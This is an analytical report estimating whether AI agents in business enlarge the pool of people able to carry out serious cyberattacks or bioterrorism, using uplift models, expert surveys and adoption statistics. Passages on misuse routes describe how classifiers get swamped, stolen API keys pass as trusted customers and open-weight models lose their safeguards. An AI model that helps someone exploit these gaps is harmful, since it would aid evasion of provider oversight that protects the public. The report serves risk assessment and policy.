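# Does the spread of AI agents in business enlarge the pool of people able to do serious cyber or biological harm?

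## What the question is and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is an AI model that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or other software. Companies now buy agents as ordinary office software, for work on budgets, sales reports and computer code. Attackers need some of the same abilities, such as finding their way around an unfamiliar computer system or pulling together scattered technical literature. This report asks whether the spread of agents in business increases the number of people who could break into a company's network or make a dangerous pathogen if they chose to, and whether anyone could measure any increase.

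### Agents and chatbots

A chatbot asked how to fix a broken spreadsheet describes the repair and leaves the user to make it. An agent opens the file, makes the change, and if that fails, reads the error message and tries something else. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, defines an agent as a system that keeps track of its work from one exchange to the next, plans, uses outside tools and acts without a person approving every step. Under this definition, a chatbot lacks the tools and the lasting memory, and conventional office automation has no AI model.

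Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set a more practical test in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products. A product must be able to use tools at least three times without help, change things on a computer as well as read them, and cope with loosely worded instructions. They also point out that a chatbot mostly does harm through a person who acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it wrote, while an agent can do the damage directly. This difference matters a good deal for novice hackers.

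Office workers can now hand many tasks to AI agents. OpenAI launched one such agent, ChatGPT Work, in July 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) suggests starting with a month-end budget variance or a marketing brief. The agent can work on a project for hours, run jobs on a schedule, and click, type and move files in the background on the user's computer. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) lists similar uses, including sending emails, declining meetings, reorganising folders, and starting a task whenever a certain message arrives. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that teams can build once and share, within permissions that their organisation sets.

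These products come with controls. Microsoft has the user approve each action, and OpenAI lets a company's administrators restrict tools and inspect what the agent did. User approval protects a business from an agent's mistakes but does little against users who mean harm, because they approve the actions themselves. Only the administrators' records offer much chance of catching them.

### Latent misuse capacity

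Latent misuse capacity is the ability to cause serious harm among people who have the tools but do not currently use them for harm, or who need only one more step to be able to cause it. The capable pool is the number of people who could complete a given harmful task with the tools available to them, whatever their intentions. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and find weaknesses, have been in the capable pool for cyberattacks since long before AI.

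Capacity turns into harm only if a person has access to a capable tool, the skill to use it, any materials the task requires, and the intent to do it, and is not stopped by a model that refuses or a provider that notices and closes the account. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives a similar list for biology, where risk depends on what the AI can do, the user's expertise and intent, access to laboratory tools and materials, and safeguards.

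The commercial spread of AI agents affects these parts very unequally. It directly provides access and some of the skill, since the agent does the technical work and the user only has to direct it. It does not provide a laboratory, and there is no obvious reason why using an agent at work would make anyone more malicious. A larger pool therefore need not mean more attacks. If nearly all the newcomers have no wish to hurt anyone, the pool could grow a hundredfold while the number of attackers hardly grows. The concern is the few people who already wanted to do harm but lacked the skill, and formal models of the pool are attempts to estimate how many there are.

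### What counts as serious

Most computer crime falls below the line for serious harm. Phishing, which means using deceptive messages to trick people into giving up passwords and similar information, is a costly nuisance, but a fluent swindler could write the email without AI. The question here concerns whole tasks, either carrying a network intrusion from first entry to final goal or producing a dangerous pathogen.

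Legislators define serious harm by its outcome. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, concern risks of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses nearly the same figures for a single incident.

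AI developers also need a threshold they can test a model against before anyone is harmed, and their thresholds differ. In OpenAI's middle tier for cyber offence, a model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". In the top tier, which the company elsewhere calls Critical, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack from only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the top tier.

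Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale", so Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could pass OpenAI's middle threshold without reaching Google's. In July 2026 they found no formal cyber threshold at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A person who breaks into a mid-sized firm with an agent's help has completed a serious task but will probably have done far less than a billion dollars of damage. The capable pool is a count of people who could complete the task, and the harm they would do has to be estimated separately.

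For biology, the companies' lower thresholds are more alike, at least in wording. Each describes meaningful help to people of modest skill or means, and OpenAI and Anthropic refer specifically to known or "non-novel" threats. OpenAI defines novice actors as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", but "novice" ordinarily means someone with no training in the field. Counts based on the two definitions would differ enormously.

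### Why biology differs from hacking

Every stage of a cyberattack happens on computers, where AI agents work, so a more capable agent can help at any stage. A biological attack also requires physical work. Anterola and colleagues divide it into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and sort them by the barriers an attacker faces. At the planning stage, the barrier is mostly information. Later, the barriers are physical materials or tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire in the lab and that written protocols leave out.

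They estimate the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances at each stage, each conditional on success at the stages before it. In an invented example, a would-be attacker has a 20% chance of getting the planning right and a 5% chance at each of two laboratory stages. The overall chance is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. An AI model that raises the planning figure to 80% raises the overall chance fourfold, to one in 500. Success is still unlikely for any one person, but the chance that someone succeeds is higher if a great many people try. The calculation also gives too low a figure if a stage has several interchangeable routes and only one is counted.

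The boundary between the two kinds of harm can move. DNA synthesis, the commercial manufacture of genetic material to order, turns a digital design into a molecule, and Chan and colleagues regard it as a natural place for a check. They also describe laboratory robots that take instructions from software, which could in time let agents do some bench work. Some experts cited in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) think that, for now, equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures remain significant obstacles for a novice.

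### More than before, and compared with what?

Uplift is the change in what a person can achieve with AI compared with other resources such as the internet, though the term is also used in other ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI safety institute applies the term to bad actors and harmful tasks. It also found that OpenAI has used the word for a model's improvement over its predecessor, which involves no human.

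Marginal risk is the risk that a model or release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Its baseline rises with every release, whereas OpenAI measures help to biological novices against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. Ten successive models could each add so little that every release looked harmless, yet together add a lot to what was possible in 2021. Risk could build up in the same way as resellers and corporate contracts are added one at a time. For a question about spread, the fixed baseline is less misleading, though marginal risk is the right measure for a company deciding about a single product.

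A dual-use capability serves both lawful and harmful ends, so no one can tell from a request alone what it is for. Searching software for flaws, for example, involves the same steps whether the person intends to repair them or exploit them.

### Five routes to a larger pool

Most users reach an AI model through a distribution layer made up of cloud platforms, app builders, resellers, employers and the developer's own sales channel. Nearly all the agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues are built on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies therefore supply the underlying technology, while many others distribute it, and some of these distributors know far more about the user than the developer does. Business adoption could enlarge the pool by five routes through this layer.

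The simplest route is that more people have access. An employer that buys agents for its staff gives them to people who would never have looked for one. Consumer products also widen access. OpenAI, for example, made ChatGPT Work available in its desktop app on every plan, including the free one. Adoption surveys and providers' user counts are relevant to this route, but they count accounts and firms rather than people who could complete an intrusion.

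People also learn to direct agents. Someone who spends a year splitting projects into pieces, checking results and rescuing stuck agents picks up a general skill that can be used for more than business tasks such as budgeting. The best evidence on what people can achieve by directing AI comes from controlled trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. A good trial shows what effect AI access had for those people, on that task, with that model, but not how many people outside the laboratory would try to do harm.

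Attackers can reuse much of the software that makes AI agents useful to businesses. This software, known as scaffolding, connects a model to other programs, stores its instructions and keeps long tasks on track. In its governance framework, OpenAI treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, partly because better scaffolding may later bring out more of them. Evidence about this route to harm comes from tests of complete agents and from case reports such as those in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describe individual operations that the company disrupted.

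Misuse can hide among lawful traffic, and it becomes harder to find as that traffic grows. Providers run classifiers, separate programs that read prompts or outputs and block or flag those they judge dangerous. Suppose one conversation in a million is malicious and a classifier wrongly flags one lawful conversation in a thousand. Reviewers would then face about a thousand false alarms for each real case. If lawful business grew tenfold and the number of malicious users stayed the same, they would face about ten thousand. Some corporate customers also have zero data retention, a contract under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs, so investigators have little to examine later. The main evidence here is enforcement data, meaning what providers publish about accounts they have investigated or banned. Anthropic drew one such dataset from 832 accounts that it banned for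 cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts, so the dataset leaves out any misuse they missed.

Lastly, criminals can steal business access or buy it from someone willing to resell it. Software usually reaches a model through an API key, a secret code that also bills the use to an account. To the provider, anyone using the key looks like the customer, with the customer's good reputation and sometimes its wider permissions. Insiders already have access, and Chan and colleagues single them out because they can bypass verification and monitoring. Case reports are nearly the only public source on this route, and we can't tell from them how common it is.

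Attack statistics are relevant to all five routes, because if the pool grew enough to matter, it should eventually produce more attacks or worse ones. But they are also the hardest evidence to interpret. Bengio and colleagues note that a rise in recorded attacks could reflect help from AI or better detection.

### What pushes the other way

Defenders buy the same agents as attackers. Software owners can use them to find and repair flaws before an attacker finds them, and security teams can use them to sort alarms and respond to break-ins. Whether attackers or defenders gain more, known as the offence-defence balance, is an open question. Bengio and colleagues identify one disadvantage for defenders: a hospital or power company needs assurance that an AI tool is reliable before depending on it, while an attacker can use a tool that often fails.

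Providers use safeguards such as classifiers and bans, and some also offer trusted access, which opens riskier capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. Anterola and colleagues include the type of access as a multiplier in their estimates of harm, with ordinary public access set at 1 and restricted access below 1. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, can score above 1, because users can remove the safety features and run the model without a provider monitoring its use. Providers' safeguards therefore reduce the number of people able to do serious harm only to the extent that open-weight models are less capable than commercial ones.

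Physical work remains hard even with AI agents, which protects against biological harm but offers almost no protection against hacking. An office agent can already use the command line as an intruder would, but it cannot culture a virus, and few of the firms that pay for such agents own a laboratory. In those that do, staff may already have the materials and bench skills, so an agent would add less to what they can do.

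## Models of how many people could do serious harm

The simplest model of how many people could do serious harm treats skill as a single number. Suppose a harmful task needs skill T, so the capable pool is everyone whose skill is above T. If AI agents provide uplift u, people can use them to complete tasks that would otherwise need u more skill than they have. Everyone with access to agents and skill between T − u and T then joins the pool.

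### A worked example

In this invented example, 100 million people use agents, and their skill follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The task requires skill 3.09 standard deviations above the average (the standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average). That much skill is found in 0.1% of users, or 100,000 people. If an AI model lowers the required skill by one standard deviation, the share who can do the task rises to about 1.8%, or 1.8 million people, which is 18 times as many.

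If one person in a million wants to carry out the attack, regardless of skill, the pool contains on average 0.1 would-be attackers before the uplift and 1.8 after it. The chance that the pool contains at least one would-be attacker rises from about 10% to about 84%.

The same uplift multiplies the pool more when the task is rarer:

| Bar, in standard deviations above the average | Pool before | Pool after uplift of one standard deviation | Growth |
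|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 million | 15.9 million | 7-fold |
| 3.09 | 100,000 | 1.8 million | 18-fold |
| 4 | 3,200 | 135,000 | 43-fold |
| 5 | 29 | 3,200 | 110-fold |

When the bar T is far above the average, an uplift of u multiplies the number of capable people by roughly T/(T − u) × e^(Tu − u²/2). This factor rises steeply with T, but the number of people added falls. For the hardest task in the table, uplift multiplies the pool by 110 and adds about 3,100 people. If one person in a million is a would-be attacker, the expected number of would-be attackers among them is 0.003. Such an increase is worth worrying about only if a single success would be catastrophic.

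The pattern also depends on the assumption that skill follows a bell curve. If skill followed a power law, in which extreme values are much more common, lowering the required skill by the same amount would multiply the pool by a smaller factor for harder tasks. Modellers have to assume a distribution because nobody tests whole populations on network intrusion or virology.

In this calculation, a moderately better AI model can enlarge the pool almost as much as a fivefold increase in users. If a tenth of the 100 million people use agents, the pool is about 273,000. If half use them, it is about 965,000, or 3.5 times as large. Keeping adoption at half and raising the uplift from one standard deviation to one and a half would nearly triple the pool again. Even this probably overstates the effect of business sales on the number of attackers, since a person set on doing harm can sign up for a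 consumer product without waiting for an employer to buy one.

### Who gains from the help

The model gives everyone the same uplift, but only the uplift to people just below the bar changes the size of the pool. In the worked example, these are the users between 2.09 and 3.09 standard deviations above the average. An average user who gains a full standard deviation still falls far short of the bar, and an expert was already in the pool. If the users just below the bar gained only half a standard deviation, the pool would grow to about 480,000 instead of 1.8 million.

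Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A trial on novices could therefore find almost no uplift even while AI was making more people with a little training capable of serious harm.

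The sliding bar leaves out the possibility that an agent does the task itself instead of adding to its user's skill. In that case, the pool stays at 100,000 until the agent can complete the whole task, then jumps to include nearly everyone who can get it to try. Hacking is closer to this picture than biology is, because all of it happens on computers. Small gains in human performance from one release to the next would give little warning of such a jump.

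### Chains of steps

A single skill score also doesn't show how steps combine. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each of which half the population can do. Only one person in 1,024 can do all ten if success at each step is independent of the others, but half the population can if the same people succeed at every step. Real skills fall between these cases, so multiplying average success rates, which assumes independence, will usually underestimate the pool.

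When every step of an attack is necessary, the pool can be no larger than the number of people who can do the hardest step, however much AI helps with the rest. If five million people could plan a biological attack with AI and 20,000 could do the laboratory work, the pool would be at most 20,000. In an additive score, however, such as the one Anthropic uses to rate the risk from banned accounts, a high mark on one item can make up for a low mark on another.

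Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain of this kind to ask who would most likely be behind a biological disaster. In their model, actors' power follows a power law, so there are many weak actors and very few powerful ones. An actor's chance of success at each independent step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. They found that a powerful actor is the most likely culprit, even though weak actors are far more numerous. With fewer steps, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits.

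In an invented example, one state laboratory has a 90% chance of success at each step, 10,000 amateurs have a 10% chance each, and all of them try once. Over six steps, the laboratory can expect 0.53 successes and the amateurs 0.01 in total. Over four steps, the laboratory can expect 0.66 and the amateurs 1, and over three steps the amateurs can expect 10.

An agent that reliably takes over a step in effect shortens the chain. But Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one most limits who can succeed. Removing three easy planning steps from a biological attack would then change little if the laboratory work stayed as hard. The model is useful for comparing kinds of attacker, but it does not estimate how many people could carry out an attack, and its results depend on the assumed distribution of power.

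### A count for biology

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to estimate how many people could make a known virus and start an epidemic, alone or in groups of up to five, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Righetti multiplies the number of people in three populations by their chance of success in the laboratory and their chance of overcoming obstacles outside it, such as getting materials and avoiding the police. This gives the pool of capable people. Righetti then calculates expected deaths per year by multiplying that pool by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic and the likely death toll.

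Righetti then considers a future AI system that can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. The scenario assumes that a trial has found that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus in the laboratory. Righetti stipulated this result and did not observe it. The central estimates are:

| | PhDs with biology laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
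|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success, now | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Laboratory success, with AI coaching | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Success outside the laboratory | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try each year, now | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Would try each year, with AI coaching | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

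Righetti's simulations estimate the current pool at 89,000 people, with a 90% range of 23,000 to 405,000. With AI coaching, the estimate rises to 981,000, with a range of 206,000 to 4.87 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These figures do not account for any safeguards.

The pool grows 11-fold in these estimates, but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers belong to groups with less intent. Righetti gives PhDs a higher rate of intent because they are more aware that such an attack is possible, and because people are more likely to attempt something they expect to succeed at. The second reason also implies that AI could increase intent by making success look more likely, so Righetti doubles the rate for the other two groups in the coaching scenario. Without that doubling, risk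 rises about 4.4-fold at the central values. A good part of the increase therefore comes from an assumption about motives, for which there is very little evidence.

The size of the pool also depends on how long people persist. Righetti estimates that among people who spend a month on such a project, about a third would still be working on it after three months and 8% after a year. In a survey of experts and experienced forecasters, the median answers implied that 63% of successes by science graduates would come from people who kept going for at least a year. To enlarge the pool much, AI would have to speed up the work enough for people who would otherwise give up after three to six months to finish it.

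The inputs vary greatly in quality. Counts of degree-holders start from good American statistics, which Righetti scales up to the world. Estimates of laboratory success rest largely on expert opinion, and the experts' answers span several orders of magnitude. Righetti estimated intent from other rare events. Known attempts to assassinate American presidents suggest about 0.1 attempts per million people per year, while past cases of terrorists who might have chosen an epidemic weapon suggest about 0.01. The figure of 0.03 for science graduates lies between those two rates.

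Righetti's paper gives two figures for how often people who succeed in the laboratory also succeed outside it. In the text, Righetti raises the rate to 50% because such people are probably competent at other things too, but the table of central estimates has 26%. Using 50% for both non-PhD groups would make the starting pool about three-quarters larger.

Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. The experts' median pool rose from 75,000 to 350,000, and their median yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. This effect is in the same direction as Righetti's but smaller. The reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's estimates, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

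The amount of harm also depends on more than the size of the pool. In another scenario, AI also helps attackers identify more dangerous pathogens. The pool stays at 981,000, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

### Experts first, or novices in large numbers

Some biosecurity writers think it is more important to watch experts than novices. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should get dangerous help from a model well before a beginner can. Past attackers also had training. People with graduate degrees led the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's attempt to make biological weapons, and the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States was an anthrax researcher. On this view, a company that waits for novices to succeed in trials before adding safeguards will add them too late.

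The usual reply is that novices vastly outnumber experts. In Righetti's groups, people without the relevant PhD outnumber PhD holders by nearly 1,500 to one. If one person in a million in each group wanted to cause an epidemic, the non-experts would include 220 such people and the experts 0.15.

But this works only if novices can succeed and are about as likely as experts to try. On Righetti's central values, PhDs account for roughly three-quarters of the attack risk now, even though there are very few of them. With AI coaching, their share falls to about a fifth. Both sides can therefore be right about different periods. Experts are the greater danger until AI helps large numbers of other people complete the laboratory work, and evidence about experts should come first.

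*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that most of the risk comes from poorly resourced people and groups, because many of them would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Its estimate of how many would want to is much higher than Righetti's. The essay attributes the small number of past bioterrorist attacks mostly to technical limits, while Righetti gives more weight to how rarely anyone has tried.

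Some critics say both camps concentrate too much on individuals. Al Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former American defence official, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the risk-chain model, who say that the field is too focused on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects states and organised groups. A count of capable individuals would leave out five people who each have only one of the five necessary skills, even though together they may be able to do the task. Chan and colleagues also expect organised groups to turn information from AI into practical ability more easily than lone actors, because groups can pool skills and equipment.

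### Models of cyber risk

For cyberattacks, the most detailed published models estimate financial losses. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of them, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

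In a hypothetical case, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected annual loss is $20 million. If AI raises each of these four numbers by half, the loss grows about fivefold, to $101 million, although the number of groups has grown by only half. Higher losses alone are therefore poor evidence that more people have become capable.

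Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what intruders do. The attacker must succeed at every step included, and each step's probability is conditional on success at the one before. The conditional probabilities partly account for the links between steps, but the method leaves out partial success, so an intruder who steals half the files counts as having failed.

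The starting values come from law enforcement, government agencies, security companies and the specialist press, and mostly date from before attackers made much use of AI. One expert reviewed each model. To estimate the effect of AI, the team used two sets of test problems, one of hacking puzzles and one of real software flaws. It asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given problem. The estimated effect of AI therefore depends on the experts' judgement of what a test result means for real attacks.

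Nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and they covered only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small firms. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This model alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. For the other models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, answer in the role of five different security experts. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as Claude's.

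The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and they disagreed more on harder test problems. The number of attackers is one of those quantities, which makes the pool harder to measure. That number also differs from the number of people capable of serious harm, because the cyber models count only people who would attempt an attack.

Murray and colleagues found that the AI systems available in October 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine models, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Systems able to solve all the test problems increased the risk considerably further. All four factors contributed, and AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions, but published them because they let critics find the particular estimate they dispute. *A Methodology for Quantitative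 AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, adds that a forecast of more than $1 billion in yearly damage is easier to test than a forecast of "significantly" more risk.

None of these models includes the spread of agents through business. Murray and colleagues compare a world where attackers get no real benefit from AI with one where they all have unrestricted access to it. Righetti counts people by education and wealth, whether or not they use AI. Either model could add an adoption rate, but to be useful, it would have to be the rate among people who are close to being able to do serious harm or among those who intend harm. Ordinary customer figures don't measure adoption in either group.

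### Testing for a threshold

AI companies often need a yes-or-no answer about a particular model before they release it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to get one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Before the test begins, the researchers, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, set who may take part, what kind of attack the test covers, and how large an improvement counts as "material uplift".

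In the study, 527 participants with limited training wrote plans for attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear case, plans to obtain and smuggle material for a weapon. One group worked with an AI model from the start, another used only the internet, and a third used the internet on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second day. This design measures help with writing a new plan separately from help with improving an existing one. Specialists rated the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI.

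Uplift counts as material if, on at least one measure, the difference is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons and is at least 10% of the measure's range. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Biology gave the least cause for concern, although specialists rated 19% of the AI-assisted biological plans as having expert-level instruction or better. After Amazon added safeguards, the researchers retested the model and it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

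Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the ratings are informed guesses about whether they would work. For biology, the researchers required participants to have taken at least one relevant university course and excluded anyone with a biology degree. They argue that people with no training could not act on a model's advice, and that including people who are already capable would confuse existing skill with uplift. But biology graduates are far from certain to be capable already. Righetti gives science and engineering graduates in general only a 1% chance of success in the laboratory, and they account for the largest share of the added risk in the coaching scenario. The test may therefore have left out some of the people closest to having the necessary skill.

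A rule based on average scores can also miss growth in the pool. Suppose, again with invented figures, that plans receive marks out of 100 with a standard deviation of 14, and that AI raises every mark by 7 points, or half a standard deviation. The gain is below the 10-point threshold, so it does not count as material. But if marks follow a bell curve and a workable plan needs a mark at least 3.09 standard deviations above the original average, nearly five times as many people now produce a workable plan.

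## Counting business users of AI agents

A modeller who wants to include an adoption rate in a model of how many people could do serious harm would need to know how many people can run a suitable agent. Business surveys measure the share of firms that use AI of any kind, which is easier to count. Even these estimates range from a quarter of firms to nearly nine in ten for 2026.

### A quarter of firms, half, or nearly all

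Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the results, reports that 25.0% had done so in the period ending on 1 November 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier. Firms have adopted AI slightly faster than they planned to. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20% and 23% of firms surveyed from December to May expected to be using it within six months.

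The result depends heavily on the wording. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", and Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* objected that a software company would hardly know how to answer. The Bureau now asks about any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that about 12% of firms with 250 or more employees said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026. In October 2026 the Bureau also replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, but this barely changed the results. Every version lists "virtual agents" or something similar as one of several examples of AI, so a firm with a customer-service bot gives the same answer as a firm whose programmers run agents all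 day.

Ramp, which handles company cards and bills, measures AI use by payments instead. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives Ramp's figure for September 2026 as 55.9% of businesses, counting any that paid for an AI product or service that month. Payment records include purchases that a survey respondent might not know about, but they miss free tools. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American firms, although the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents the payment figure as a share of "all businesses".

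Counting the firms that pay for AI also reveals little about how much they use it, because each firm counts once regardless of what it spends. In Ramp's July data, reported by the technology news site TechInformed, the median firm that paid for AI spent $12 per employee a month, while the median among the top 1% was $7,401. If a subscription costs $20 a month, $12 per employee would cover three employees in five.

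The highest figure comes from a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten of the 1,719 respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Benaich notes that 36% of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, so the survey is a poor guide to ordinary firms.

Official figures elsewhere are closer to the American one. About 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The most common use was analysing written language, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Statistics Canada reported 19.2% for the year to spring 2026, using a narrow question like the one the Census Bureau dropped. The figure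 from a survey of more than 2,000 small firms for the OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) was much higher, at 61%, according to Entnerd's *OECD Study*. But the sample was not representative, and the survey counted the use of any application with AI in it.

### Why workers and firms give different answers

The share of employees who work at firms using AI is higher than the share of firms using it, because large firms employ most workers and are more likely to use AI. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but have 56.2% of the employees, according to Federal Reserve tables cited by TechInformed. Averaged over the six surveys to early October 2026, 40.7% of these firms used AI, against 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed Census Bureau data from the winter of 2025–26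 and found that 18% of firms used AI and that those firms had 32% of the employees.

The Federal Reserve (2026) reports a much higher employment-weighted figure of 78% for late 2025. Firm size can't explain the gap, because both figures already give large firms more weight. The figures probably differ because of who answered and what they counted as use. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, with around 78% in the United States. An executive who has approved a single pilot can truthfully say that the firm uses AI. Only about one business in ten responds to the Census Bureau, and the person who fills in the form may not know about the pilot.

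Surveys of workers count individual users rather than firms. In May 2026, 45.2% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs, up from 40.7% in November 2025, according to *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). Fewer use it often. In a different survey, 28% used it at least once a week, according to *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026).

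The time spent using AI is also modest. Workers used generative AI for 6.3% of all work hours in May. If users work the same hours as everyone else, they spent about 14% of their work time using it, or between five and six hours in a 40-hour week. The executives in the four-country survey averaged an hour and a half a week.

### Agents are a small and badly measured part

The most quoted figure on agents specifically comes from Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026), which introduced the company's Cyber Pulse security report. It is based on usage records for agents that customers built with Copilot Studio and Agent Builder, two Microsoft products that require little or no programming. An agent counted as active if someone used it, or it ran by itself, at least once in the last 28 days of November 2025. Just over 400 agents, each used once at a different company, would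 be enough to produce the headline figure. The figure could also be too low, because it leaves out agents built with other tools. It counts companies rather than users, and an agent that drafts proposals or sorts security alerts need not have access to a command line.

Britain has a more representative figure, though it is old. *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey by the government's technology department (DSIT), covered 3,500 firms with at least five employees between February and May 2025. It found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those firms had "agentic AI", which is about 1% of all firms surveyed.

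Even that 1% includes technologies that few people would call AI agents. The department's examples of agentic AI were autonomous vehicles and robotic process automation, which is software that repeats fixed steps in office tasks. Among firms that used AI or planned to, agentic use was at least as common in farming, mining, manufacturing and energy (12%) as in information and communication (10%), which suggests that some respondents had machinery in mind. In follow-up interviews, very few businesses could say what "agentic AI" meant.

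Programmers are the group most likely to have an agent with a command line. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, describes a survey of 1,100 developers and other technology workers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The survey found that use of agents at work had risen sharply in a year, though most organisations still limited what agents could do unsupervised. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that agent use across all organisations was still at an early stage in 2025.

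Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced a more useful breakdown, with separate spending figures for ordinary subscriptions, coding agents and direct use of models by software. Coding agents generally come with a command line, so the figures for them track the relevant product. But they measure spending, and one busy programmer can cost as much as a department of occasional users.

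### Agents the employer has not approved

Microsoft also reported that 29% of employees had used unapproved agents for work, which a company headline described as "nearly one in three employees". The figure comes from a July and August 2025 survey of 1,725 people in charge of data security. They are not a sample of employees in general, though they may know their own habits and have a fair idea of their colleagues'.

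The evidence for unapproved use of AI in general is better. Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it in their tasks at 23% of firms, sometimes where the firm had not formally adopted it. Worker surveys suggest a larger gap. In November 2025, 40.7% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, but firms that reported using AI employed only about 32% of the workforce. At face value, at least a fifth of the workers using AI had an employer that did not report using it. The comparison is rough because the Census Bureau leaves out farms and self-employed people without staff.

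Britain shows the same pattern. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in mid-2026 that 55% of workers used AI for work or education, while 35% of firms with ten or more employees used it. The ONS suggests that some employees use the tools independently of their employers. Larger firms, where most people work, were also much more likely than small ones to be unsure how many of their staff used AI.

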